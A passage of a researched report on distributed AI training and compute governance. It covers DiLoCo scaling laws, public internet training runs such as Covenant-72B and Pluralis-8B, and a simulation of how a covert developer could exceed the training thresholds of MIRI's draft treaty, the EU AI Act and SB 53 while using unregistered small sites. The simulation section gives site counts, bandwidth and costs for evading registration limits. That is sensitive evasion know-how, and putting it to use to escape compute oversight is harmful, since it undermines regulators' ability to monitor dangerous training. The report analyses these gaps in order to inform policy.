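| Ordinary data parallelism | 85 | 183 | 17 | 37 |
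| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A site with fewer chips takes longer over each step, so it can manage with a slower connection. With 5-second steps and 4-bit numbers, 150 Mbps is enough to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. This counts against exempting slow links, because the small sites a covert developer would use also need the least bandwidth.

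One experiment did use distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary on Google DeepMind's website, reports that researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The team's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional method, as a company normally would. The run demonstrated only the method's speed, and the evidence on quality comes from the Gemma models. The links were also faster than a very good office line, which runs at 1 Gbit/s.

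Most of this evidence comes from Google researchers, and not everyone has reproduced it. In *What Happens When nanochat Meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker and colleagues found that their version of DiLoCo was worse than ordinary training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team acknowledges this result and argues that it shows DiLoCo needs to work well from the start, since later fine-tuning doesn't repair the damage.

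### How the penalty depends on size and replicas

Each of these experiments covers only a few combinations of model size and replica count. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) varied both systematically to derive scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas and tuned the settings for each combination. The replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps, and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of compute.

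They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using at most four replicas and the settings their formulas predicted. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
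| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and, up to 2.4 billion parameters, shrinks as the model gets larger. These percentages look tiny, but so are the improvements that developers buy with extra compute. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Compute grows with N², because a larger model also receives more text, so loss is roughly proportional to compute^−0.048. To make up for a loss that is 1.1% higher, a developer therefore needs

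1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.25 times as much compute.

By the same conversion, eight replicas cost a factor of about 1.9 at 90 million parameters.

The column for a single replica complicates the comparison. DiLoCo beats ordinary training even with one replica, where no communication between replicas is needed, because the outer step with its momentum helps by itself. A developer with one large data centre could therefore use DiLoCo too. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas have a 1.5% higher loss than a single replica trained with DiLoCo, which corresponds to about 1.35 times the compute.

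Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, but their largest runs with four replicas don't clearly support this. The formulas they fitted to the smaller models imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, and with eight at around 10 billion. But four replicas were still 0.3% behind at 10 billion, as they had been at 2.4 billion. Settings tuned directly for the larger models might have closed the gap.

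An exchange interval of 30 steps saves much less communication than the 500-step interval in the original DiLoCo experiments. Charles and colleagues also tested intervals of up to 300 steps on some models and found that loss increased with the interval, though less for larger models.

### Extending the results to thousands of sites

A covert developer using 16 chips per site might need hundreds or thousands of sites. Epoch AI interprets the results of Charles and colleagues as showing that training on eight nodes instead of one is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, Epoch estimates that 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same performance (10,000 ≈ 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). Ten thousand nodes would then do the useful work of about 1,700. The extra chips would be expensive,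 but this wouldn't stop a developer who could afford them.

Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and small changes in method alter it considerably. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs, with loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116 for N parameters and M replicas. Converting this to compute in the same way gives a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and almost 9 for 10,000. The formula also assumes that the percentage penalty is the same for every model size, although the penalty fell by almost two-thirds between 90 million and 2.4 billion parameters, so the true penalty for large models could be lower.

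It could also be much higher. Charles and colleagues tried several other formulas, and the one that best predicted their held-out results puts the number of replicas in the exponent of model size. This formula gives plausible results for eight replicas, but for 10,000 it would imply that larger models perform worse, which is absurd. Formulas that agree closely up to eight replicas can therefore give completely different predictions for thousands. They leave the correct form as an open problem.

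Averaging updates from very large numbers of learners is likely to cause problems. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team observed that different learners' updates are almost at right angles to one another, so they have little in common. The average of M such updates of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √M. With eight learners, it is about 35% of the original length, and with 10,000 it would be 1%. The team restores the length by averaging the lengths and directions of the updates separately. This improved results with 16 learners, but it can't restore information that the updates don't share.

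Batch size creates another difficulty because, according to the joint fit, the best total batch grows only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. Going from eight replicas to 1,000, a 125-fold increase, raises the best batch only about fivefold, so each replica's share becomes 24 times smaller. Douillard and colleagues had already written in 2023 that the combined batch is too large to use data efficiently, but that making each worker's batch smaller makes its training unstable. The poor return from 64 workers in their experiment fits this explanation.

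These experiments are also limited by model size. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the 10-billion-parameter runs of Charles and colleagues, with 200 billion tokens, took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are above the level at which MIRI's draft would put training under oversight, but the prohibited level of 10^24 is about 33 times the larger figure, and the EU's threshold is more than 300 times it. Charles and colleagues also simulated the traffic for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. With exchanges every 300 steps and no 4-bit compression or overlap, it would need 1.7 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy half the time, compared with 324 Gbit/s for ordinary training.

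Researchers have successfully combined some of these methods. Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo both use infrequent exchanges, fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers. A covert developer training a very large model over home-speed links might also need heavy sparsification, a pipeline between sites and thousands of participants, and the errors from each method could add up or reinforce one another. Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and expects some to fail. But it is optimistic that enough will work to keep bandwidth from limiting the size of decentralised runs any time soon.

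## Public training runs over the internet

Most of the experiments described so far calculated how much bandwidth a method would need. Several start-ups have trained models over real internet connections, on chips that many owners contributed. They recruit in public and release their models, so outsiders can examine the results.

The table lists the main runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run and compares it with INTELLECT-1 and with Consilience, a model from the start-up Nous Research. The figures for the other two runs come from Pluralis, the start-up that organised them, in *What is Agora?* and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Compute is again 6 × parameters × tokens.

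| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Contributors' hardware | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 machines with eight H100s each | 82% |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | probably data-centre chips | – |
| Node0-7.5B, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | over 1,700 consumer chips | – |
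| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, plus Pluralis's own | – |

### Data-centre chips behind ordinary connections

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, and the machines synchronised every 100 steps by exchanging 8-bit numbers. They computed for about 38 minutes between synchronisations, which took 8.3 minutes on average. Companies such as Hugging Face lent machines, as did individuals whom the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) identifies only by username. But every machine, including those lent by individuals, held eight H100s, which are data-centre hardware.

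Nous Research chose the participants for Consilience in advance. It had trained an earlier 15-billion-parameter test model on chips from cloud companies including Oracle and Lambda, and its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* presents the company's training network as a way to use idle chips in data centres. Consilience therefore probably ran on similar hardware.

Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips join its run. Participants trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged heavily compressed updates through online storage. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each participant limited to 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads.

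These numbers are hard to reconcile. The compression sends 64 of every 4,096 numbers, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, so one update comes to

72 billion × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 16 billion bits,

or about 2 gigabytes. With 20 participants, each has to download 19 such updates, and at 500 Mbps this takes ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case every site had a connection of several gigabits per second. If the whole site had only 500 Mbps, its chips would still have been computing more than 60% of the time. The run therefore supports the claim that internet-grade links are workable for a model of this size, but the figure of 94.5% may depend on faster ones.

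### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues tested the three models alongside others trained in ordinary data centres. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers on three of their seven tests. Guessing would give a score of about 25% on each.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
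| LLaMA-2-7B, centralised | 8 × 10^22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2, centralised | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, centralised | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the compute. However, Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and developers have since learned to choose much better training data. Covenant AI also finished its run with 14 billion tokens of selected instructions, code and mathematics, which improved the model's scores on the harder tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. The scores rule out a disastrous loss of quality, but the differences in data could easily hide a loss equivalent to 1.5 or even 2 times the compute.

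Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests despite using almost five times as much compute, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. The reason is unclear, but part of its training text was computer code or in languages other than English, which these tests don't measure, and the people who tested it work for a competitor. Nous Research had mainly wanted to find out whether training at this size was possible over the internet, and announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move "from provability to performance". Consilience shows that a distributed training run of 2.9 × 10^23 operations doesn't necessarily produce a model as capable as that much compute allows.

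INTELLECT-1's ability seems more typical for its training compute. Epoch AI rates its general ability at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a Chinese model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute.

### Home hardware

Pluralis has tried harder than any other company to use the chips people have at home. It uses pipeline parallelism, so each contributor holds one stage of a few layers and must constantly exchange data with the others. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a passage of about 4,000 tokens, whose intermediate results take five seconds to travel from one layer to the next at 100 Mbps. Pluralis's compression reduces this to 0.05 seconds.

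Its first public run, Node0-7.5B, attracted more than 1,700 consumer chips, some on connections as slow as 80 Mbps. Machines dropped out so often that the remaining ones sometimes averaged their updates with only 10% of their partners. Snewin explains that the team let copies of the same stage diverge because repeating every failed exchange would have taken too long. The run also ended early, after about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the usual ratio, and used less than 3% of INTELLECT-1's total compute. It showed that many home computers can take part in one run, but not that they can produce a competitive model.

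Pluralis-8B, a more serious attempt, ran for 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Its loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a machine with eight H100s would have. Avraham and colleagues found that training a 1-billion-parameter model tolerated a tenfold difference in speed between machines. Training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging, and recovered once the failing machines were removed.

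Pluralis-8B was only partly a home-computer run. Pluralis allowed only its own machines, which had fast and reliable connections, to do the averaging. The company was also operating 92% of the computing power when a snapshot of its public dashboard was taken, with 61 machines connected. The whole network then had a peak speed of 28,420 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 29 H100s, so outside contributors were supplying the equivalent of roughly two. Their share may have been higher at other times. Even at the 170,000 tokens per second that Avraham and colleagues give for the run, the network's total power was equivalent to only about 41 H100s.

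In September 2026 Pluralis tested a new version of its system by training a 13-billion-parameter model on only 62 billion tokens. Every large public run that produced a good model has therefore relied on data-centre chips, and the best run with home hardware relied heavily on one company's machines.

### Why reinforcement learning suits slow links

After pretraining, developers usually improve a model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it practises tasks that a computer can mark. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing answers. The machines that write them need a recent copy of the model, but they don't need to communicate with each other, and they send back mostly text.

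The machines can also write answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, since answers from the previous version are still useful for training. This removes most of the waiting, because some machines can keep writing answers while others train the next version and the new version is sent over the internet in the background.

Prime Intellect used this arrangement in 2025 to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues explain in *INTELLECT-2* that a trusted central cluster did the training, while contributors' hardware, ranging from gaming chips to machines with eight H100s, generated the answers. Each round needed 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 questions. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. A round of training took about 22 minutes, so the central chips were rarely idle. The contributors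 did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster, or more than 80% of the total.

A contributor with a 100 Mbps line would need 83 minutes for the same download and would fall almost four rounds behind. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that answers up to four rounds old did no harm. Whether larger models tolerate the same delay is uncertain.

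INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on competition mathematics problems from 2024, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, which left little room for improvement. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but weak evidence about quality because nobody repeated it in a data centre. Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

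In *RL Post-Training on Macs* (July 2026), Miahi, a researcher at Pluralis, used 14 Apple computers in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, one of them his own laptop, to generate answers with an 8.3-billion-parameter model, while a single B200 did the training. The model had to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research papers, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to use the search tool at all, because the share of questions on which it searched rose from 22% to 83%.

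The Macs stored each parameter as an 8-bit number, and most training updates are too small to change a number after rounding. The B200 therefore only had to send the parameters that changed, typically 0.55% of them. This reduced a typical update from 9 gigabytes to 82 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds to send over a 100 Mbps connection. The B200 usually waited less than two seconds for data between steps, and 13 or 14 Macs were enough to keep it busy.

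Miahi acknowledges two limits of the method. Each Mac must have enough memory for the whole model, and the training step still happens in one place. RL also has to start from a pretrained model. A developer can download one if its owner has published the parameters, but otherwise has to pretrain one first, which requires more communication than RL.

### The gap to the largest models

In December 2025 Epoch AI compared the largest decentralised runs, at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, with the largest models of any kind, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap was about 1,000-fold. But decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, which Epoch AI converts to about 20-fold a year, while the largest models were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year and close after

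ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, presumably from unrounded numbers. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the 600,000-fold increase took a full five years, growth was only 14-fold a year, and catching up would take about six and a half years.

A more serious difficulty would be obtaining enough chips. Growth of 20-fold a year compounds to 3.2 million-fold over five years. Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge how far decentralised networks could expand.

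The first is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, which simulates how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the training compute of GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. This estimate is generous, because Folding@home's volunteers worked on independent pieces and lost no time to synchronisation, and few projects stay at their record size for 100 days.

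Bitcoin miners have invested around $30 billion in their machines because the network pays for their work. Those machines can't train AI models, but the same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison has some basis because Covenant AI also rewards its participants, through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor. However, it is unclear whether a shared AI model could earn enough to attract that much investment.

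The third comparison is with the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimated at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centres had about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. Many of the remaining chips may be idle at times, but nobody knows how many, or how many of their owners would lend them. Pluralis estimates that its own software could reach 8 gigawatts of idle consumer chips, more than half of it in Apple computers. But the company is estimating its own market, and the figure measures electrical power, which is a poor guide to how fast the chips could train a model.

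Epoch AI concludes from the first two comparisons that networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expects this to sustain the present growth for three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, compute would grow 50-fold in only 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Either way, the growth would end before decentralised runs caught up.

One of Epoch AI's inputs also appears to be ten times too high. Epoch AI gives the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B as 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10^16 with 20 participants, including the pauses for communication. Epoch AI's range of 30- to 3,000-fold also fits the lower number. The fastest decentralised network was therefore several thousand times slower than a leading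 data centre.

The runs of 2026 haven't kept up with the trend. Covenant-72B, the largest of them, used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and both are within the range that Epoch AI gave for 2025. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest models of 2025 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and if the compute used for the largest models grew another fivefold in 2026, the gap is now around 6,000-fold. The trend is uneven because it is based on a handful of runs, and one well-funded project could change it. But on present evidence, volunteers are very unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, as Epoch AI also concludes.

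### How far a covert run would resemble them

A covert developer doesn't need to match the frontier. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used almost half of that. At the speed calculated above, the same 20 groups of chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five months. Each group would be slightly too large to escape registration, since eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s. But the whole network equalled only about 360 H100s, so a developer could avoid registration by dividing it among 23 sites, each with the equivalent of 16 H100s.

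Many of the problems these projects solved come from relying on strangers. Covenant AI had to assume that some participants would cheat to collect rewards. A program tested updates on small samples of text to see whether they improved the model. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on their assigned text, which is a sign of copying. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 updates went into the model, partly because Covenant AI kept spare participants in case others dropped out. Prime Intellect also had to check that contributors to INTELLECT-2 were running the correct model.

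An organisation that owns all the machines can skip these checks and use every update. It can also buy identical chips, keep them running and plan the length of the run. Covenant AI had to change its training schedule partway through because fewer participants joined than it had expected. In the Pluralis-8B run, a new machine that started from an outdated copy spent 500 steps catching up before its work counted fully. In these respects, a single organisation could do more with the same chips and connections than the public runs did.

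In other respects, the public projects make covert training look easier than it would be. They advertise for participants, display their progress on public websites and send their data through well-known companies such as Cloudflare. A covert developer would have to acquire hundreds of chips, install them at many addresses and keep them working without attracting attention.

The successful runs also had few participants. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 copies of the model in training and Covenant-72B at most 20. If Covenant AI's method were used with 1,000 participants, each would have to download 2 terabytes after every 20 minutes of computing, which would take almost nine hours at 500 Mbps. A larger network would need a different way of combining updates. The public runs are strong evidence that a few dozen well-equipped sites can train a model together at around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but they don't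 show whether a thousand sites could do so at the scale of today's largest models.

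## What simulation says about training on unregistered chips

The largest public run combined updates from about 20 groups of chips, too few to show how hundreds or thousands of small sites would perform. In May 2026, Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, studied that case with a simulator, which uses losses measured in small experiments to calculate what the total would be in much larger runs. He didn't train any models. The simulated developer uses only groups of chips small enough to stay unregistered under the draft agreement that Rahman's colleagues wrote, so the study tests that agreement.

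### The simulated developer

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who wants to train a model like Llama 3.1-405B. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, which is more than most laws and proposals would allow without extra duties. The developer works under four restrictions:

- no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration limit in MIRI's draft;
- each site has an internet connection of 100 Mbps;
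- messages between sites arrive after a delay of 100 milliseconds;
- a run lasts at most 740 days.

The delay has almost no effect, because it adds only a tenth of a second to the 80 seconds a gigabyte takes to send at 100 Mbps. The assumed bandwidth is ordinary. Rahman cites average speeds of 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads in the United States, and 207 and 47 Mbps in China. When he repeated one simulation with these averages, the cost was the same as at 100 Mbps for the American connection and about 12% higher for the Chinese one.

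The simulator covers only pretraining, which needs more computing and communication than the later stages. Rahman reasons that a developer who can pretrain a model could fine-tune it fairly easily. He also assumes that an authority is searching for the sites, using satellite images, inspections and data on internet traffic, electricity and water. But the simulator doesn't calculate the chance of discovery, so its costs apply to a developer who isn't caught.

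### From operations to quality

The simulator keeps track of three quantities. It starts from the number of operations that the chips perform for training, which is again 6 × parameters × tokens. It multiplies this by an efficiency factor, η, to get the local-equivalent compute, meaning the compute that a single data centre would need to do the same useful work. A second factor, χ, gives the quality-adjusted compute, the amount a single data centre would need for an equally good model if it chose the best model size:

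local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

The efficiency factor is the product of up to four others:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

Each lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.9 means that the developer loses 10% of the compute.

The first, η_H, represents the loss from exchanging updates rarely. Rahman sets it to 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps replicas work alone between exchanges and α is smaller for larger models. With 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91. Because of the logarithm, waiting ten times as long lowers η_H by only another 0.05. The loss is between 2% and 10% in most of the simulated runs.

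Compression is cheaper still. The second factor, η_comp, is 0.99 when the sites shrink their updates about 150-fold. Rahman took both numbers from Covenant-72B.

Most of the loss comes from η_rep, which covers the divergence between replicas. The average of models that have drifted too far apart may be worse than any of them. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them could be on the hill that separates the valleys. η_rep ranges from 0.90 for a few replicas to 0.15 for many. Rahman assumes the loss is smaller for larger models, based on the scaling laws described earlier.

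The last factor, η_act, applies only if several sites share one replica in a pipeline. They have to compress the intermediate results they pass along, which introduces errors, and some sites wait while others work. But a pipeline lets the developer train a model too large for the memory of a single site.

Memory is also the reason for χ. For any amount of compute, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training text. A developer with one big cluster can choose that balance, but a small site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Adding more sites then means training a model of the same size on more text, which researchers call overtraining, and each additional token improves the model less.

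η_act includes the time that chips spend waiting within a pipeline, but none of these factors includes the time they spend waiting for updates from other replicas. Waiting for other replicas reduces how many operations the chips perform in 740 days, so the developer has to buy more chips to reach a given total. A run can therefore have a fairly high η even if its chips are idle most of the time.

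### What the runs would cost

Rahman estimates that the developer could pass 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million, 10^25 for $31 million and 10^26 for $3.8 billion. These are the thresholds in MIRI's draft, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, respectively. The table shows the cheapest arrangement he found for each target, with three well-known models for comparison. Dividing the local-equivalent compute by the efficiency gives the number of operations performed.

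| Target | Sites | Cost | Operations performed | Efficiency (η) | Local-equivalent compute | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $30.7 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 37% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | $91.3 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 26% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 15% | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
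| GPT-5 | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 1.6 × 10^26 | 42% | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 39% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman's costs cover only hardware, and leave out electricity, premises, staff and spending on secrecy. He roughly doubles the price of the chips to include servers and networking equipment, though part of that increase pays for connecting servers into a large cluster, which separate small sites might not need. The figure for 10^25 predates the memory limit that MIRI added to its definition of a covered cluster. That limit would raise the figure by about half.

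Efficiency falls steadily as the number of sites rises to 625, then jumps from 15% to 42%. In the two largest runs, the developer links sites into pipelines and the replicas exchange updates much more often. This keeps the replicas from diverging as much, but the chips have to wait for the exchanges. The published figures imply that chips perform about 40% of the operations they could at peak 8-bit or 16-bit speed in the smaller runs, but less than 3% with 4,706 sites. The 625-site run performs as many operations as the 4,706-site run at about an eighth of the cost, although its operations do less useful work.

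A slow connection therefore becomes a much bigger disadvantage as the run grows. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as it would in one cluster. He gives no such ratio for 10^26 FLOP, but his other figures imply that the distributed run costs 38 times as much. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for 740 days and lost nothing to distribution, the hardware of about 124 sites would be enough and would cost around $100 million.

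### Passing a threshold is cheaper than that

Rahman measures his targets in local-equivalent compute, but the laws and the draft agreement count the operations the chips actually perform. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires developers to count either the operations in the format they use or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, and to count inefficient operations in full.

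By that measure, the 34-site run performs 2.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the EU's threshold. About 13 such sites would pass it, for roughly $12 million instead of $31 million. The cost difference is much larger for California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The 101 sites in the GPT-4 comparison already perform 8.1 × 10^25 operations for $91 million. If slightly more sites worked equally well, about 125 of them would pass 10^26 for around $113 million instead of $3.8 billion.

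The $3.8 billion is therefore the cost of doing as much useful work as a data centre that performs 10^26 operations. A developer could exceed the legal threshold for $113 million, but the resulting model would be much weaker, with quality-adjusted compute probably below 10^25. This is some comfort for a regulator who cares about what a model can do. But it also means that the number of operations is a less reliable guide to a model's danger in a distributed run than in a single data centre.

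The developer would "violate" the European and Californian laws only by ignoring the duties that come with a model trained above their thresholds, since neither law prohibits training one. Neither law requires anyone to register a cluster either, so a developer who wanted to evade them would have no legal reason to keep each site below 16 H100s.

### The draft's own limit needs hardly any network

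The cheapest case, with two sites, matters most for MIRI's draft. Two sites are enough to pass the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, and two replicas lose little compute through divergence. The developer might not even need the second site. By the draft's own calculation, in which chips achieve half their peak speed, a single site of 16 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in two years without sending anything over the internet. The exact figure is 731 days, nine days less than Rahman's limit. In Rahman's simulator, two sites are necessary only because the chips achieve about 40% of their peak speed, so a single site would take about 913 days.

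A developer willing to wait two years can therefore break the ban with a 10^24-operation run at a single site, and one who wants to finish sooner can use several. Five sites would perform 10^24 operations in six months for roughly $4 million. This conflicts with the claim in the draft's explanatory notes that the registration limit makes an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow". The technical evidence is also strongest for runs of this size, because they need few replicas and experiments have already tested eight or 16.

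The draft sets a lower limit for models that already exist. It classes any further training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a single unregistered site reaches that amount in 73 days. Rahman does not cover this case because he considers only pretraining. It needs no network either, provided that the model fits on the site. The draft's registration limit slows prohibited post-training much less than it slows prohibited pretraining.

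### Where connection speed starts to matter

Rahman also varied the bandwidth while holding the target at 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. This is the most direct test of whether a rule should distinguish fast connections from slow ones.

| Connection | Sites | Cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $12.9 million | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million | 4.5 × 10^24 |
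| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $118.6 million | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Cutting the connection speed from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps multiplies the cost by 2.4. Going from 100 to 30 Mbps multiplies it by almost four, and going from 30 to 10 Mbps multiplies it by more than 23. At 10 Mbps, the developer uses thousands of sites whose chips compute only about 1% of the time and spend the rest waiting for one another.

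MIRI's draft sets its threshold at 25 Gbit/s, 25 times faster than the fastest connection in the table. Rahman puts the cost of training at 100 Mbps at three times that of a single cluster, which implies that a single cluster would cost about $10 million for the same target. At 1 Gbit/s the developer pays $12.9 million, so even a perfect connection could save only about another $3 million. Connections of 1 Gbit/s and 25 Gbit/s are therefore nearly equivalent for a run of this size, and lowering the threshold to 1 Gbit/s would change very little.

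The bandwidth threshold would have to be between 10 and 30 Mbps, about a thousand times lower than it is, to make training impractical. That is slower than the average home upload speed in the United States or China, so the exemption for slow links would cover almost no ordinary connections. In the simulation, no threshold separates both homes from data centres and harmless groups of chips from dangerous ones, as the drafters had hoped one would.

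Work on a different kind of bandwidth rule suggests a similar conclusion. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) examined whether a monitor could restrict the links between machines in a known data centre so that the owner could run existing models there but not train new ones. The limits they consider suitable for this are far below 25 Gbit/s. They say that Rahman asks whether slow links justify leaving chips unmonitored, while they ask what happens if a monitor makes links much slower than normal.

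The last column shows that the five runs don't produce equally good models. The most expensive run produces the best one, because its pipelines hold a larger model and avoid overtraining. Some of the extra cost at 10 Mbps therefore goes towards a better model. This can't explain a 23-fold increase, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of quality would rise somewhat less steeply than the costs in the table.

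The test also covers only one target, 10^25. At 10^26, the developer needs thousands of sites even at 100 Mbps, and the chips already spend most of their time waiting, so a faster connection would probably save far more money than at 10^25. A bandwidth threshold of 1 Gbit/s or 100 Mbps could still raise the cost of the largest runs, while doing little to hinder runs of the size that MIRI's draft prohibits.

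### How good the models would be

Rahman concludes that unregistered hardware could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers repeats the claim, calling the results "frontier-level models". The simulator's own measure of quality doesn't support this.

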